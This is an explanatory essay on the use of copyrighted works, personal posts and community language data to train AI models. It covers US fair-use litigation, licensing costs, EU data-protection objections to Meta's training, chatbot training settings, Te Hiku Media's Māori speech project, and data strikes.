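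The disagreement is over whether copyright protects authors from all competition that copying makes possible, or only from competition by works that borrow their expression. Some authors take the narrower view. The Authors Alliance, which represents writers who favour wide access to their work, warns in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". If dilution counts against AI companies, it might one day count against people who learn a genre by reading it.

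The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that individual rights are a poor fit for such a collective harm. The leave-one-out test supports this. If one romance novel were removed from the corpus, the model would almost certainly produce romances just as well, so the novel's author would struggle to show that copying her book caused the flood. Thousands of authors suing together would have a better argument, since removing all their books might make a real difference.

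### American law in late 2026

No American appeals court has yet decided whether training a generative model is fair use. Because *Bartz* settled, none will review Alsup's ruling on training in that case, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges.

The closest appeal concerned a search engine that Ross Intelligence had trained on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions on its Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defence. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes this as the first such ruling by a US appeals court. Ross had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor to Westlaw, and its product found existing opinions instead of writing new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach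 Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases soon.

Both sides are already arguing over the ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS. The Copyright Alliance, an umbrella group for rights holders, published *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to give headnotes copyright protection. The ruling probably helps copyright owners most where an AI product replaces the particular service it was trained on, and helps novelists much less.

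Judge Sidney Stein in New York will make the next big decision, in the combined lawsuits of The New York Times, other publishers and the Authors Guild against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. He had not ruled by mid-November.

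The sums at stake could be far larger than Anthropic's settlement. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. If the court counted each work separately and awarded only $750 for each, damages would total $8.1 billion.

The US government has sided with OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) describes the September brief as apparently the government's first in the AI training cases, and notes that it is only advisory. In the brief, the government rejects the market dilution theory and argues, as Sag does, that Chhabria's discussion of it was a side remark, since Meta won anyway. But the Copyright Office, also a federal body, had endorsed the theory in a 2025 report. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI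 Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the Office's answer on fair use depended on the facts, including where the training material came from and whether owners were already selling licences.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, proposed a compromise that Stein could adopt. Rijo reports that the foundation considers training ChatGPT's models probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably not. News publishers might gain more from winning the second point, because answers that use fetched pages compete with today's articles.

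### What a licence buys

Some owners have sold licences without waiting for the courts. In its brief to Stein, the Copyright Alliance (2026) cites agreements between The New York Times and Amazon, Axel Springer and OpenAI, and Getty Images and Perplexity, as well as several music licences from record companies. Online platforms also sell their users' posts.

Collecting societies, which license works on behalf of many owners and share out the fees among them, are entering the market too. In 2024 the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States added some uses of AI within companies to its annual licence. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced in April 2025 that it was developing a licence for training generative models.

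A developer that buys a licence may be paying for permission to train, clean copies of an archive, the right to show current articles in a chatbot's answers, or a promise not to sue. News deals often combine these, so their headline price is a poor measure of what training data alone is worth.

Most licence prices are secret. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its parent company, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. It later reported that Amazon pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Staff journalists seldom own the copyright in their articles, so they have no automatic claim to this money and normally can't veto the deals.

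In 2024 HarperCollins gave some of its authors more say by offering them a three-year training licence that each could refuse. The licence would pay $5,000 per title, half of it to the author, and the reported terms limited how much of a book the model could reproduce. The author's $2,500 is more than an author's usual half of the Anthropic payment.

### The argument over paying for everything

The title of Kupferschmid (2026), *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, states the rights holders' position. In its brief to Stein, the Copyright Alliance argues that "robust licensing markets for AI training exist" and that the law should therefore recognise lost licence fees as harm.

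Copyright owners have a useful precedent in a 1994 ruling by the appeals court above Stein, which held that the oil company Texaco needed permission to photocopy journal articles for its researchers. Publishers already had a workable way to sell that permission, so the judges counted the lost fees against Texaco. Each AI licence strengthens the comparison. Sag answers that payments for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, don't prove a wider market for training rights, and that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses anyway. Texaco's researchers used the articles for their original purpose, so Stein could distinguish the case if he finds that training is transformative.

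OpenAI made the developers' case in a post of 30 October 2026, "Fair use benefits everyone". Rijo reports that OpenAI credits fair use with "a critical role in driving innovation that benefits everyone" and accuses The New York Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". OpenAI quotes 20 supportive briefs in the post and mentions none from the other side. Public benefit doesn't explain why developers should pay for chips and engineers but not for text. Sag gives a better, practical reason: "Content licensing at internet scale is impossible."

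A rough calculation supports him. At HarperCollins's price, a book of 100,000 words costs about 3.75 cents per token. Buying the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, the public web corpus, at that rate would cost

15 trillion × $0.0375 ≈ $560 billion.

Nobody would pay book prices for ordinary web pages. If a developer instead spread $1 billion evenly over the same tokens, the historian with a million words online would receive about $89.

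Finding her could use up much of that. The court expected administering the Anthropic settlement to cost about $15 million, or $31 per listed work, and those works were registered books with identifiable publishers, more than 170 of whom supplied contact details. For 99.5% of the books, the administrator sent notices that were not returned as undeliverable. This is strong evidence that developers could find the owners of most commercially published books if they had to. But for anonymous forum posts and abandoned websites, there is often nobody to ask, and the payment would be tiny.

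Licensing therefore looks practical for books, news archives and music, but impractical for the web if developers must negotiate page by page. A collecting society could cover more of the web. Nordic countries already use extended collective licences, which include copyright owners who never joined the society unless they opt out. Such licences would get money to more writers, but again only those who know they can opt out would have control.

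Cost also affects who can build models. The digital rights group EFF warns that court rulings could leave AI to "the whims of an oligopoly". At $5,000 each, three-year licences for all the books on the Anthropic list would cost about $2.4 billion. A leading developer might be able to pay that, but the team behind Olmo 3, which cost about $2.75 million to train, could not. This is a serious objection to compulsory licensing at a uniform price, though lower fees for small developers or an exemption for research would answer much of it. Even with free text, the market has not been very open so far, because few companies can afford the computing that the most capable models need.

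### Knowing what a model was trained on

Authors can't refuse, charge for or sue over a use of their work that they don't know about. Most writers don't have the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* used to draw up a list of works. Those plaintiffs could compare the pirate libraries' catalogues with copyright registrations, and their lawsuit forced Anthropic to hand over records.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether they include copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them, but it does not have to name individual works.

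The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training content. Under the European Commission's template, most developers must describe their main datasets and name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. That list would probably include a national newspaper but almost certainly not the historian's small site.

A proposed California law, AB 412, would go further and require developers to document the registered copyrighted works they use. Joe Mullin of EFF, in a June 2026 article that Techdirt republished, objects that the bill "demands information that often does not exist". The Copyright Office has no machine-readable list that developers could check their training data against, and an owner can register some works, such as private software, without making a copy public. A forum post may not show who wrote it. Mullin adds that large companies would hire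 compliance teams, while independent developers might give up.

The objection is a convincing argument against requiring developers to identify every registered work on the web. It is much weaker for books, which usually have titles and ISBNs, and it doesn't rule out a simpler kind of disclosure. Common Crawl records the address of every page it copies. A developer that uses the archive could publish a searchable list of those addresses without knowing who owns the pages, and the historian could look up her own site.

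## Users who object to training on their posts and chats

When people post on Facebook or talk to a chatbot, the company that wants to train on their words also runs the service. They have no robots.txt file to edit, so they depend on the settings and forms the company gives them. In Europe, they also have a legal right to object to some uses of their personal data. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested that right in May 2025, when it began training on European users' posts.

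### Meta's claim to European posts

Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train its models on public posts and comments by adults in the EU, and on people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. It wanted the models to learn European dialects, humour and local knowledge, and it ruled out training on private messages with friends and family. Datenschutz Hamburg, the city's data protection authority, wrote in its guide *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training covered everything adult users had ever made public on their profiles, including photographs and videos.

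The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. The most familiar is consent, which people must give before their data is used. Meta relied instead on "legitimate interest" under Article 6(1)(f), which lets a company use data without asking if it passes three tests. The company must be pursuing a lawful interest, it must need the data to do so, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own.

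Anyone whose data a company uses on this basis may object under Article 21. The objection must rest on the person's particular situation, and the company may continue if it can show compelling grounds. Meta, however, has told users that it accepts every objection, with or without a reason, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026).

Critics wanted Meta to ask users for consent before training AI on their posts. When Meta first announced the plan in June 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. The Norwegian Consumer Council, in *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024), called the opt-out process deliberately cumbersome. Meta paused the plan that month after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns. The commission leads supervision of Meta across the EU because the company's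 European headquarters is in Ireland.

### Two court cases and an open complaint

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists several changes Meta had made by May 2025, with an easier objection form, a longer notice period, and measures to strip some identifying details from the data. The statement is not a ruling that the training is lawful. The regulator required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked, and could still use its other powers.

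The statement came out the day before a hearing in Cologne, where the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia had asked the Higher Regional Court for an emergency ban. The court refused on 23 May, after the quick review used in such cases. It accepted that Meta needed large amounts of regional data and that there was no reliable substitute. The judges reasoned that anyone who posted publicly after 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement, should have expected this use. They accepted that people could not have foreseen it when they wrote older posts, but said those people could still object or make the posts private.

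That reasoning works less well for people who appear in someone else's posts. The judges acknowledged that these people cannot stop the use themselves, and that schools, kindergartens and businesses could not object on behalf of their pages. But they thought the harm was small because the material was already public and Meta had removed some identifying details. The GDPR also has a general ban on processing sensitive data, such as health information, and the training data certainly contained some. The court held that, for untargeted AI training, this ban takes effect only after the person concerned asks for removal, which people are unlikely to do if they don't know the post exists.

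In *AI hot mess* (2025), the legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch objects that the court gave too much weight to the Irish regulator's one-page statement, which cites no provision of the GDPR. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had told the hearing that he would start an urgent procedure against Meta in Germany, but he dropped the plan after the ruling to keep the European position consistent. In August a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a Dutch foundation's application because it saw no urgency. Neither case produced a full ruling on whether the training is lawful.

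Ireland has not settled the question either. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists an inquiry opened that year into the social network X's use of personal data for AI training, but none into Meta's. The commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) describes how the regulator again raised risks and made recommendations before training began. Tobias Judin of Norway's data protection authority told Digi.no that the Irish case against Meta was still open in November 2026, 17 months after training started. Delay favours Meta, because a later ruling cannot easily remove the posts from models the company has already trained.

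In October 2026 Meta sought access to more material by publishing new terms for business accounts, which allowed it to use content from websites connected to those accounts to develop and train its products. Cole (2026) reports in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that after a backlash Meta removed the word "train", limited the uses to advertising and business products, and moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November. Cole adds that the revised terms still give Meta plenty of latitude. Several Norwegian news organisations won a district court order that bars Meta from introducing the change until the courts make a final ruling on whether it is lawful.

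### One objection, step by step

Suppose a teacher in Hamburg objects in November 2026 to Meta training on her posts. She logs in and submits the form, which takes about a minute. If she has linked her Facebook and Instagram accounts, one objection covers both. Once Meta confirms the objection, it should no longer train on her own public posts, photographs and comments.

Her objection comes too late for any model that Meta has trained on her posts since May 2025. German advice conflicts on whether it keeps her older posts out of the next one. *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, a guide from the German university RPTU, cites the consumer centre that sued Meta and says a late objection covers only what users publish afterwards. Datenschutz Hamburg says the objection applies to future training and doesn't mention that limit. What Meta told the court in Cologne supports Hamburg's reading. The company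 said it would leave withdrawn data out of later training, so the information would gradually fade.

A bigger gap is that the teacher's objection doesn't cover other people's posts, such as a staff photograph a colleague uploads or a post in which a friend quotes her. The colleague and the friend would each have to object, and the school could not object for its own page. She can ask them to delete the material. Meta also has a separate form for people without an account and for content that others have shared, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), but it requires more detail and supporting documents. Meta might still train on a repost on another website, because it also uses public web pages and licensed data. Judin considers it almost impossible for people to be sure that Meta isn't training on their personal data, even if they delete their accounts.

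Meta users have fewer options in the United States. Cole found that Meta's privacy settings offered the choice to object when a VPN placed the computer in London, but not when the location was in the United States. Pesch concedes that Meta has given European users more control than its rivals have. Many X users learned from a viral post that the company was training its Grok model on their posts by default.

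### How many people refuse

Meta does not appear to have published a count of objections. The closest evidence is a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, which noyb (2025) commissioned. Only 7% wanted Meta to train on their data. About 40% remembered receiving Meta's notice, and 27% had not heard of the plan. Noyb is a party to the dispute, and people who don't want their data used may not mind enough to fill in an objection form. But if the sample is representative, at most 73% of users could have objected knowingly, and the real share is probably far lower.

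Research on advertising supports that guess. In 2020 the marketing researchers Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du reported that people who had opted out of targeted advertising accounted for 0.23% of ad views in the United States. When Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, most users refused. Low opt-out rates therefore seem to reflect the effort of opting out and a lack of awareness more than approval, much as they do with the default settings of website platforms.

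### Chats with an AI assistant

People tell chatbots things they would never post, such as medical symptoms or money troubles. Anthropic used to leave consumers' chats with its assistant, Claude, out of training, with exceptions such as chats that users sent as feedback. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would train on chats from its free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. A notice asked existing users to accept new terms and showed a training switch that was already on. The final deadline to decide was 8 October, after which users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Leaving the switch on also let Anthropic keep new and resumed chats for five years, up from a previous limit of 30 days.

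Anthropic asked users whether it could train on their chats, which gave them more chance to refuse than a silent change would have, but it set the switch to allow training by default. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019, in a case about web cookies, that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A company using such a switch in Europe would need a legal basis other than consent, such as legitimate interest.

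At the end of 2025, the main settings for three assistants were:

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumers' chats | On until the user turns it off | Switch preset to on | On for adults until the user turns it off |
| How long the company keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Up to five years with training on; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | 18 months by default; up to three years if a human reviewer has read them |
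| Business accounts | Off by default | Off by default | Off without the customer's permission |
| Feedback buttons | Can release a chat for training even with the setting off | Same | Same |

People who refuse training can easily overlook the feedback buttons. If they give a thumbs-down to a bad answer about an illness, they may hand over the whole conversation.

Meta also trains on chats with Meta AI. In May 2025, Datenschutz Hamburg told users that they could not object to this. By September, the form that Pesch quotes covered both public posts and interactions with Meta's AI features, so Meta had probably widened the form. Meta promises not to train on private messages, but it may do so if anyone in the chat shares them with its AI, so one member of a family group can make that choice for the others.

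### What one refusal changes

One person's choice of settings almost certainly makes no difference to a model's general ability. Even the historian's million words were too small a share of a corpus to matter, and most people post far less.

But the same argument weakens the company's case for using her posts without asking. Need is one of the tests for legitimate interest, and a developer that would lose nothing by leaving her posts out can hardly say that it needs them. Meta can reply that it needs the posts of millions of people together, even if it could do without any one person's. But The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data* quotes noyb's founder, Max Schrems, as saying that agreement from 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users, or 40 million people, would be "clearly sufficient" to learn EU languages. His estimate is plausible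 for grammar and common idioms, but less so for the local knowledge that Meta wanted, which might depend on a few people in each town.

Volunteers might also differ from everyone else. In the survey for noyb, 10% of men but 4% of women wanted Meta to use their data. If Meta had equal numbers of male and female users and trained only on the willing ones, men would outnumber women in the data by five to two. An opt-out that few people use would distort the data much less. This is a reasonable argument for opt-outs, although Meta could correct some of the imbalance by giving women's posts more weight.

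### Personal details that a model memorises

The teacher may have good reason to refuse even if the model's behaviour stays the same for everyone else, because models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 came from the training data, including some with real people's names, phone numbers and addresses. Pesch cites later work that extracted training data from newer models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude.

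Repetition greatly increases the risk. In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. The rate therefore rose roughly with the cube of the number of copies. If the same pattern held for smaller numbers, removing one of two posts containing the teacher's phone number would cut the rate to

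(1/2)³ = 1/8

of what it had been. An incomplete objection could therefore help to protect a private detail, even though removing one copy of a widely known fact would change nothing.

The Cologne court reasoned that a detail which appears only once will probably disappear in the mass of data. That is likely for most posts, and Meta's filters should further reduce the risk that a model repeats such a detail. Some risk remains, since Carlini's team recovered some passages that occurred in only one document. Pesch worries even more about models that invent false statements about real people. An objection offers little protection against that, because a model can make up a story about anyone whose name a user types.

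Refusing training on chats can also reduce risks unrelated to what a model learns. Google's human reviewers read some Gemini conversations. A chat kept for five years is exposed to leaks and legal demands for much longer than one deleted after 30 days. Companies may also have to keep chats that users delete. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, and OpenAI had to continue preserving newly deleted ones until late September.

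## Communities that hold their own data, and communities whose platform holds it

When one person refuses to let their data be used for training, the model almost never changes. A group that refuses together could have more effect, provided it controls access to its data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, keeps its own recordings and can refuse to sell them. Reddit's users can't withhold their posts from AI companies, because Reddit holds the posts and sells access to them.

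### How Te Hiku Media built its own speech recognition

Te Hiku Media belongs to five tribes in New Zealand's far north. Its radio station has recorded elders speaking Māori since the 1990s, mainly to pass on the language as people there speak it. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of recordings, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. So the staff decided to train a computer to do it.

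Speech recognition software learns from labelled speech, which means recordings paired with the exact words spoken. Te Hiku had plenty of recordings but few labels, so it asked volunteers to read prepared phrases aloud. More than 2,500 people signed up, and in ten days they read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The result was more than 300 hours of speech, which works out at

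300 × 60 ÷ 2,500 ≈ 7 minutes each.

In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Te Hiku's own technical account, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues report that the first model was trained on nearly 400 hours of speech. They measure accuracy by word error rate, the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Successive versions cut this rate from 27% to 10%. The current model handles Māori, New Zealand English and speech that switches between the two. It has about a thirteenth as many parameters as the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

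Te Hiku collected the speech under a licence it wrote, based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) explains that the broadcaster sees itself as looking after the recordings for the people who made them, rather than owning them, and that any benefit must go back to those people. Outsiders can ask to use the data or the tools, and Te Hiku decides according to Māori custom. It chose not to release everything openly because most Māori lack the resources to profit from open technology, while large companies have them. Wired reported in 2021 that Te Hiku had turned down companies that wanted the recordings, including the American firm Lionbridge.

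The licence covers only what Te Hiku holds. It has no effect on Māori speech that other people have put online.

### Outside models learned Māori anyway

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. The Māori audio was only 0.2% of the total, but more than three times as much as Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded.

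Te Hiku's staff objected to Whisper in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Their main questions, quoted by the programmer Willison (2023), were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build and release a model from that data. On Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, mmitchell proposed retraining Whisper without Māori-language data (*Māori language governance & removal*). Even if OpenAI had agreed, anyone who had already downloaded the original model could have kept using it.

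The 1,381 hours may also be an overestimate. OpenAI's paper on Whisper found that most of the model's supposed Welsh translation data was English that software had mislabelled. Written Māori data has a similar problem. Researchers at the University of Waikato found that the Māori text in a public dataset made from Common Crawl was poor and often not Māori.

Even so, outside models have improved. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a family of Meta models for more than 1,600 languages, the largest of which beat Whisper's best version in 65 of 81 languages. *BuzzASR* (2026) gives these error rates for Māori:

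| Model | Error rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Meta, Omnilingual (larger version) | 7.82 |
| Meta, MMS (an earlier system) | 9.03 |
| BuzzASR's best Māori model | 10.06 |
| OpenAI, Whisper | 17.20 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 42.22 |
| Cohere | 74.62 |

Te Hiku's 10% comes from a different test than Meta's result, so the two figures don't show that Meta has overtaken Te Hiku. Duncan and colleagues keep Te Hiku's test private to protect the community's control over its language, so outsiders can't run their own models on it or check Te Hiku's figure.

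The choice of test matters a great deal here. Duncan and colleagues examined the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used public benchmark in which people read out translated Wikipedia sentences. They found that it had only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly. The translator had rendered "heavy" traffic as *taumaha*, which describes physical or emotional weight. Te Hiku's test has 37 speakers, including native speakers born before 1930, and much of it is conversation. As Te Hiku's model became more accurate on those older speakers, its FLEURS score got worse.

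Natural recordings can also be difficult for outside models. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested several versions of Whisper on oral history in which most versions detected Māori as the main language. When Whisper had to identify the language itself, the word error rate ranged from 12.10% for the best version to 40.65% for the worst.

The evidence suggests that a company can train a model to handle Māori usably without Te Hiku's archive, but it is much less clear that the model could transcribe the elders whose speech Te Hiku most wants to preserve. Te Hiku's data would probably help with that. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation* summarises an experiment in which Te Hiku fine-tuned Whisper on its own recordings and got far better transcriptions. Te Hiku said it still wouldn't use the model in its products because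 of how OpenAI had obtained Whisper's original training data.

### Letting communities set the terms

Other Māori projects have since taken a similar approach. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (February 2026) reported on a synthetic voice that the university was building from about 2,200 sentences read by one language expert from the Waikato-Maniapoto region. Its developer, Te Taka Keegan, wants tools that preserve regional dialects. He also thinks the community, not the university, should be the guardian of the voice, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). The project still needed outside help, and a Wellington company donated a year of hosting and computing power.

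Most language communities have no broadcaster, programmers or public grants. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, launched the Mozilla Data Collective in November 2025 to give them somewhere to share data on their own terms. Its earlier project, Common Voice, gathers recordings from volunteers and releases them with almost no restrictions. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* explains that Common Voice continues unchanged, and that the new platform serves groups that want to set conditions on how their data is used.

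Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reports that some groups want only projects in their region to use their data, some allow only research, and others accept commercial use by anyone except a tech giant. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Redefines How AI Data Is Created* (2025) promised that owners who charge for their data would receive the whole fee, with the buyer paying Mozilla another 5%. By May 2026 more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026). Owners could by then require each downloader to apply for approval, but the payment system had not yet launched.

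Licence terms are hard to enforce. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who founded the collective, told Axios that ways to enforce such terms did not yet exist and that the team was trying to build them. Mozilla's listed safeguards include watermarks and tags that identify each downloader. These might reveal who leaked a file, but proving that a company trained a model on it is much harder. Approving each request therefore protects a community more than the wording of its licence does, because the community can refuse to give the files to users it doesn't trust.

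### Reddit, Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts, but its terms give the company a permanent licence to use those posts and to let others use them. In its 2024 stock market filing, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed a deal in May 2024. As with publishers' licences, the company that controls the archive gets the money. If the $203 million had been split equally among the 73 million people who used Reddit on an average day at the end of 2023, each would have received about $2.80.

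Users had already protested in June 2023, after Reddit announced high charges for automated access to its data, starting on 1 July. Several independent developers said they would have to close their popular apps. Volunteer moderators made thousands of discussion groups private, which hid the posts from readers but left them in Reddit's possession. Reddit warned that it could replace moderators who kept their groups closed. Most groups reopened within weeks, and the charges went ahead.

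Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024. Some contributors tried to delete their best answers. The site's software prevents users from deleting many accepted answers, so some contributors replaced the text with protest messages. Moderators restored the originals and suspended accounts, in one reported case for seven days.

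Stack Overflow had a reasonable argument, since the deletions would have hurt programmers looking for help as well as OpenAI. The licence also supported its position, because contributors publish under Creative Commons terms that they can't revoke and that let anyone reuse an answer with credit and under the same terms. The company had published full copies of its answers for years, so deleting them from the site would not have removed them from copies people had already downloaded.

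A withdrawal that nobody organised may have affected Stack Overflow more. In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that activity on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, compared with similar platforms where ChatGPT was less available or less relevant. Programmers asked the chatbot instead, which had learned partly from earlier answers on the site. AI developers can keep using the old answers, but they will find fewer human explanations of new software.

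Wikipedia's volunteers also publish under a Creative Commons licence, and anyone can download the whole encyclopedia. Neither the editors nor the Wikimedia Foundation can withhold an article from an AI company that follows the licence's terms. Because the foundation can't charge for permission to use the articles, it sells a service that delivers them quickly and in a convenient format. Google was among the early customers.

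The open licence does give editors some power over Wikipedia itself. In 2002, many contributors to the Spanish edition feared that the site would introduce advertising, so they copied the articles to a rival encyclopedia and continued there. Wikipedia still carries no advertising. Reddit's users couldn't take the site's archive with them if they left.

### What happens when contributors leave

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power people gain because a company's technology depends on data they produce. People can use this power by withholding or deleting that data (a data strike), giving it to a competitor, or deliberately supplying harmful data.

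Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, used a million film ratings by 6,040 people to simulate strikes against a recommendation system, removing randomly chosen groups of users from the training data. To score the system, they held back some of each person's ratings. If someone had given four or more stars to ten of the held-back films, they took the system's top ten from the held-back films and counted how many the person had rated that highly.

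With everyone's data, the system found 77.4% of the films people liked. A list that ranked films by average rating, the same for everybody, found 76.0%. Personalisation was therefore worth only 1.4 percentage points, though the researchers argue that small gains of this kind are worth a great deal to companies like Netflix. When 30% of users went on strike, the score fell to 76.7%. The share of the benefit lost was

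(77.4 − 76.7) ÷ (77.4 − 76.0) = 0.5,

or half. A strike by 37.5% brought the system down to the level of a method from 1999.

The same 30% strike did less damage to a system with 20 million ratings, removing 37% of the benefit. Most of that loss fell on the strikers, who received the generic list because the system had no data on their tastes. People who stayed lost 4.2% of their benefit, compared with 25.4% in the smaller system. It took a strike by 77% of users to hurt them as much as the 30% strike hurt those who stayed in the smaller system.

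For a language model, the 4.2% is the more relevant figure. A chatbot can answer a programming question just as well for someone who has deleted all their posts, so a strike can work only by making the model worse for everyone. The figure may be too high, because the simulation assumed that the company would delete the strikers' data and retrain. Stack Overflow instead restored the deleted answers, and developers had other copies.

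Strikes by people with similar interests had more concentrated effects. When half of the horror fans withdrew, the drop for the remaining horror fans was about seven times as large as for other users. The loss was still small, at 0.24%, but the result suggests that specialists have more leverage than a random group of the same size. If the few experts on a new programming tool stopped publishing, a model might answer questions about that tool badly while performing just as well on general tests.

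Giving data to a rival can work better than withholding it. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, simulated a large company with all the data and a small one with almost none. They measured how far the small one had caught up as

(small company's score − baseline) ÷ (large company's score − baseline),

where the baseline is what a system achieves with very little data. Suppose the baseline is 50% accuracy, the large company scores 100%, and donated data lifts the small company to 70%. It has then closed 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%, of the gap.

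In all four tasks that Vincent and Hecht tested, donations from 20% of users closed at least 80% of the gap. If 30% of users donated and also deleted their data from the large company, the deletion added at most five percentage points. The first data a system receives helps it most, so the small company gains far more than the large one loses.

Te Hiku's volunteers did something similar when they gave recordings of their speech to a local organisation that had little labelled data. The tactic would help a company building a new general-purpose chatbot much less, because the company needs more than text and would still have to pay for computing.

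### Three sources of bargaining power

A group can bargain over data if the buyer has few substitutes, if the group controls the files, and if its members can act together. Few groups have all three:

| Group | Few substitutes? | Controls the files? | Can act together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media | Yes for elders' speech, less so for everyday Māori | Yes | Yes |
| Reddit's users | Only on some subjects | No | For a few weeks in 2023 |
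| Stack Overflow's contributors | Mainly for new questions | No | Only some did in 2024 |
| Wikipedia's editors | Probably, for the encyclopedia as a whole | No, anyone can copy them | Yes |

Reddit is in a stronger position than its users because it holds an enormous archive and can negotiate as one company. Its control is incomplete, though, because crawlers can copy public pages. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic had taken posts without permission.

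Copying also explains why lone sellers do badly. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that competition pushes the price of information towards zero because another copy costs almost nothing to make. They want trusted organisations to negotiate for large groups of writers, researchers and users, and governments to clarify when such alliances are legal. Competition law is an obstacle because independent sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel.

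A union of contributors would still need something to withhold. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even publishers may have little power if AI companies can do without licences. Better methods of measuring what each source is worth wouldn't change that. If courts decide that training on public posts requires no permission, Reddit's users could still have little to sell except future posts, however well they organised.

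### The cost of withholding

Lewis-Jong says communities shouldn't have to choose "erasure or exploitation". Many small language communities face a version of that choice. If they share their recordings, a company may sell them a product made from their own speech and keep the profit. If they refuse, phones and assistants may work badly in their language, and younger speakers may use English instead.

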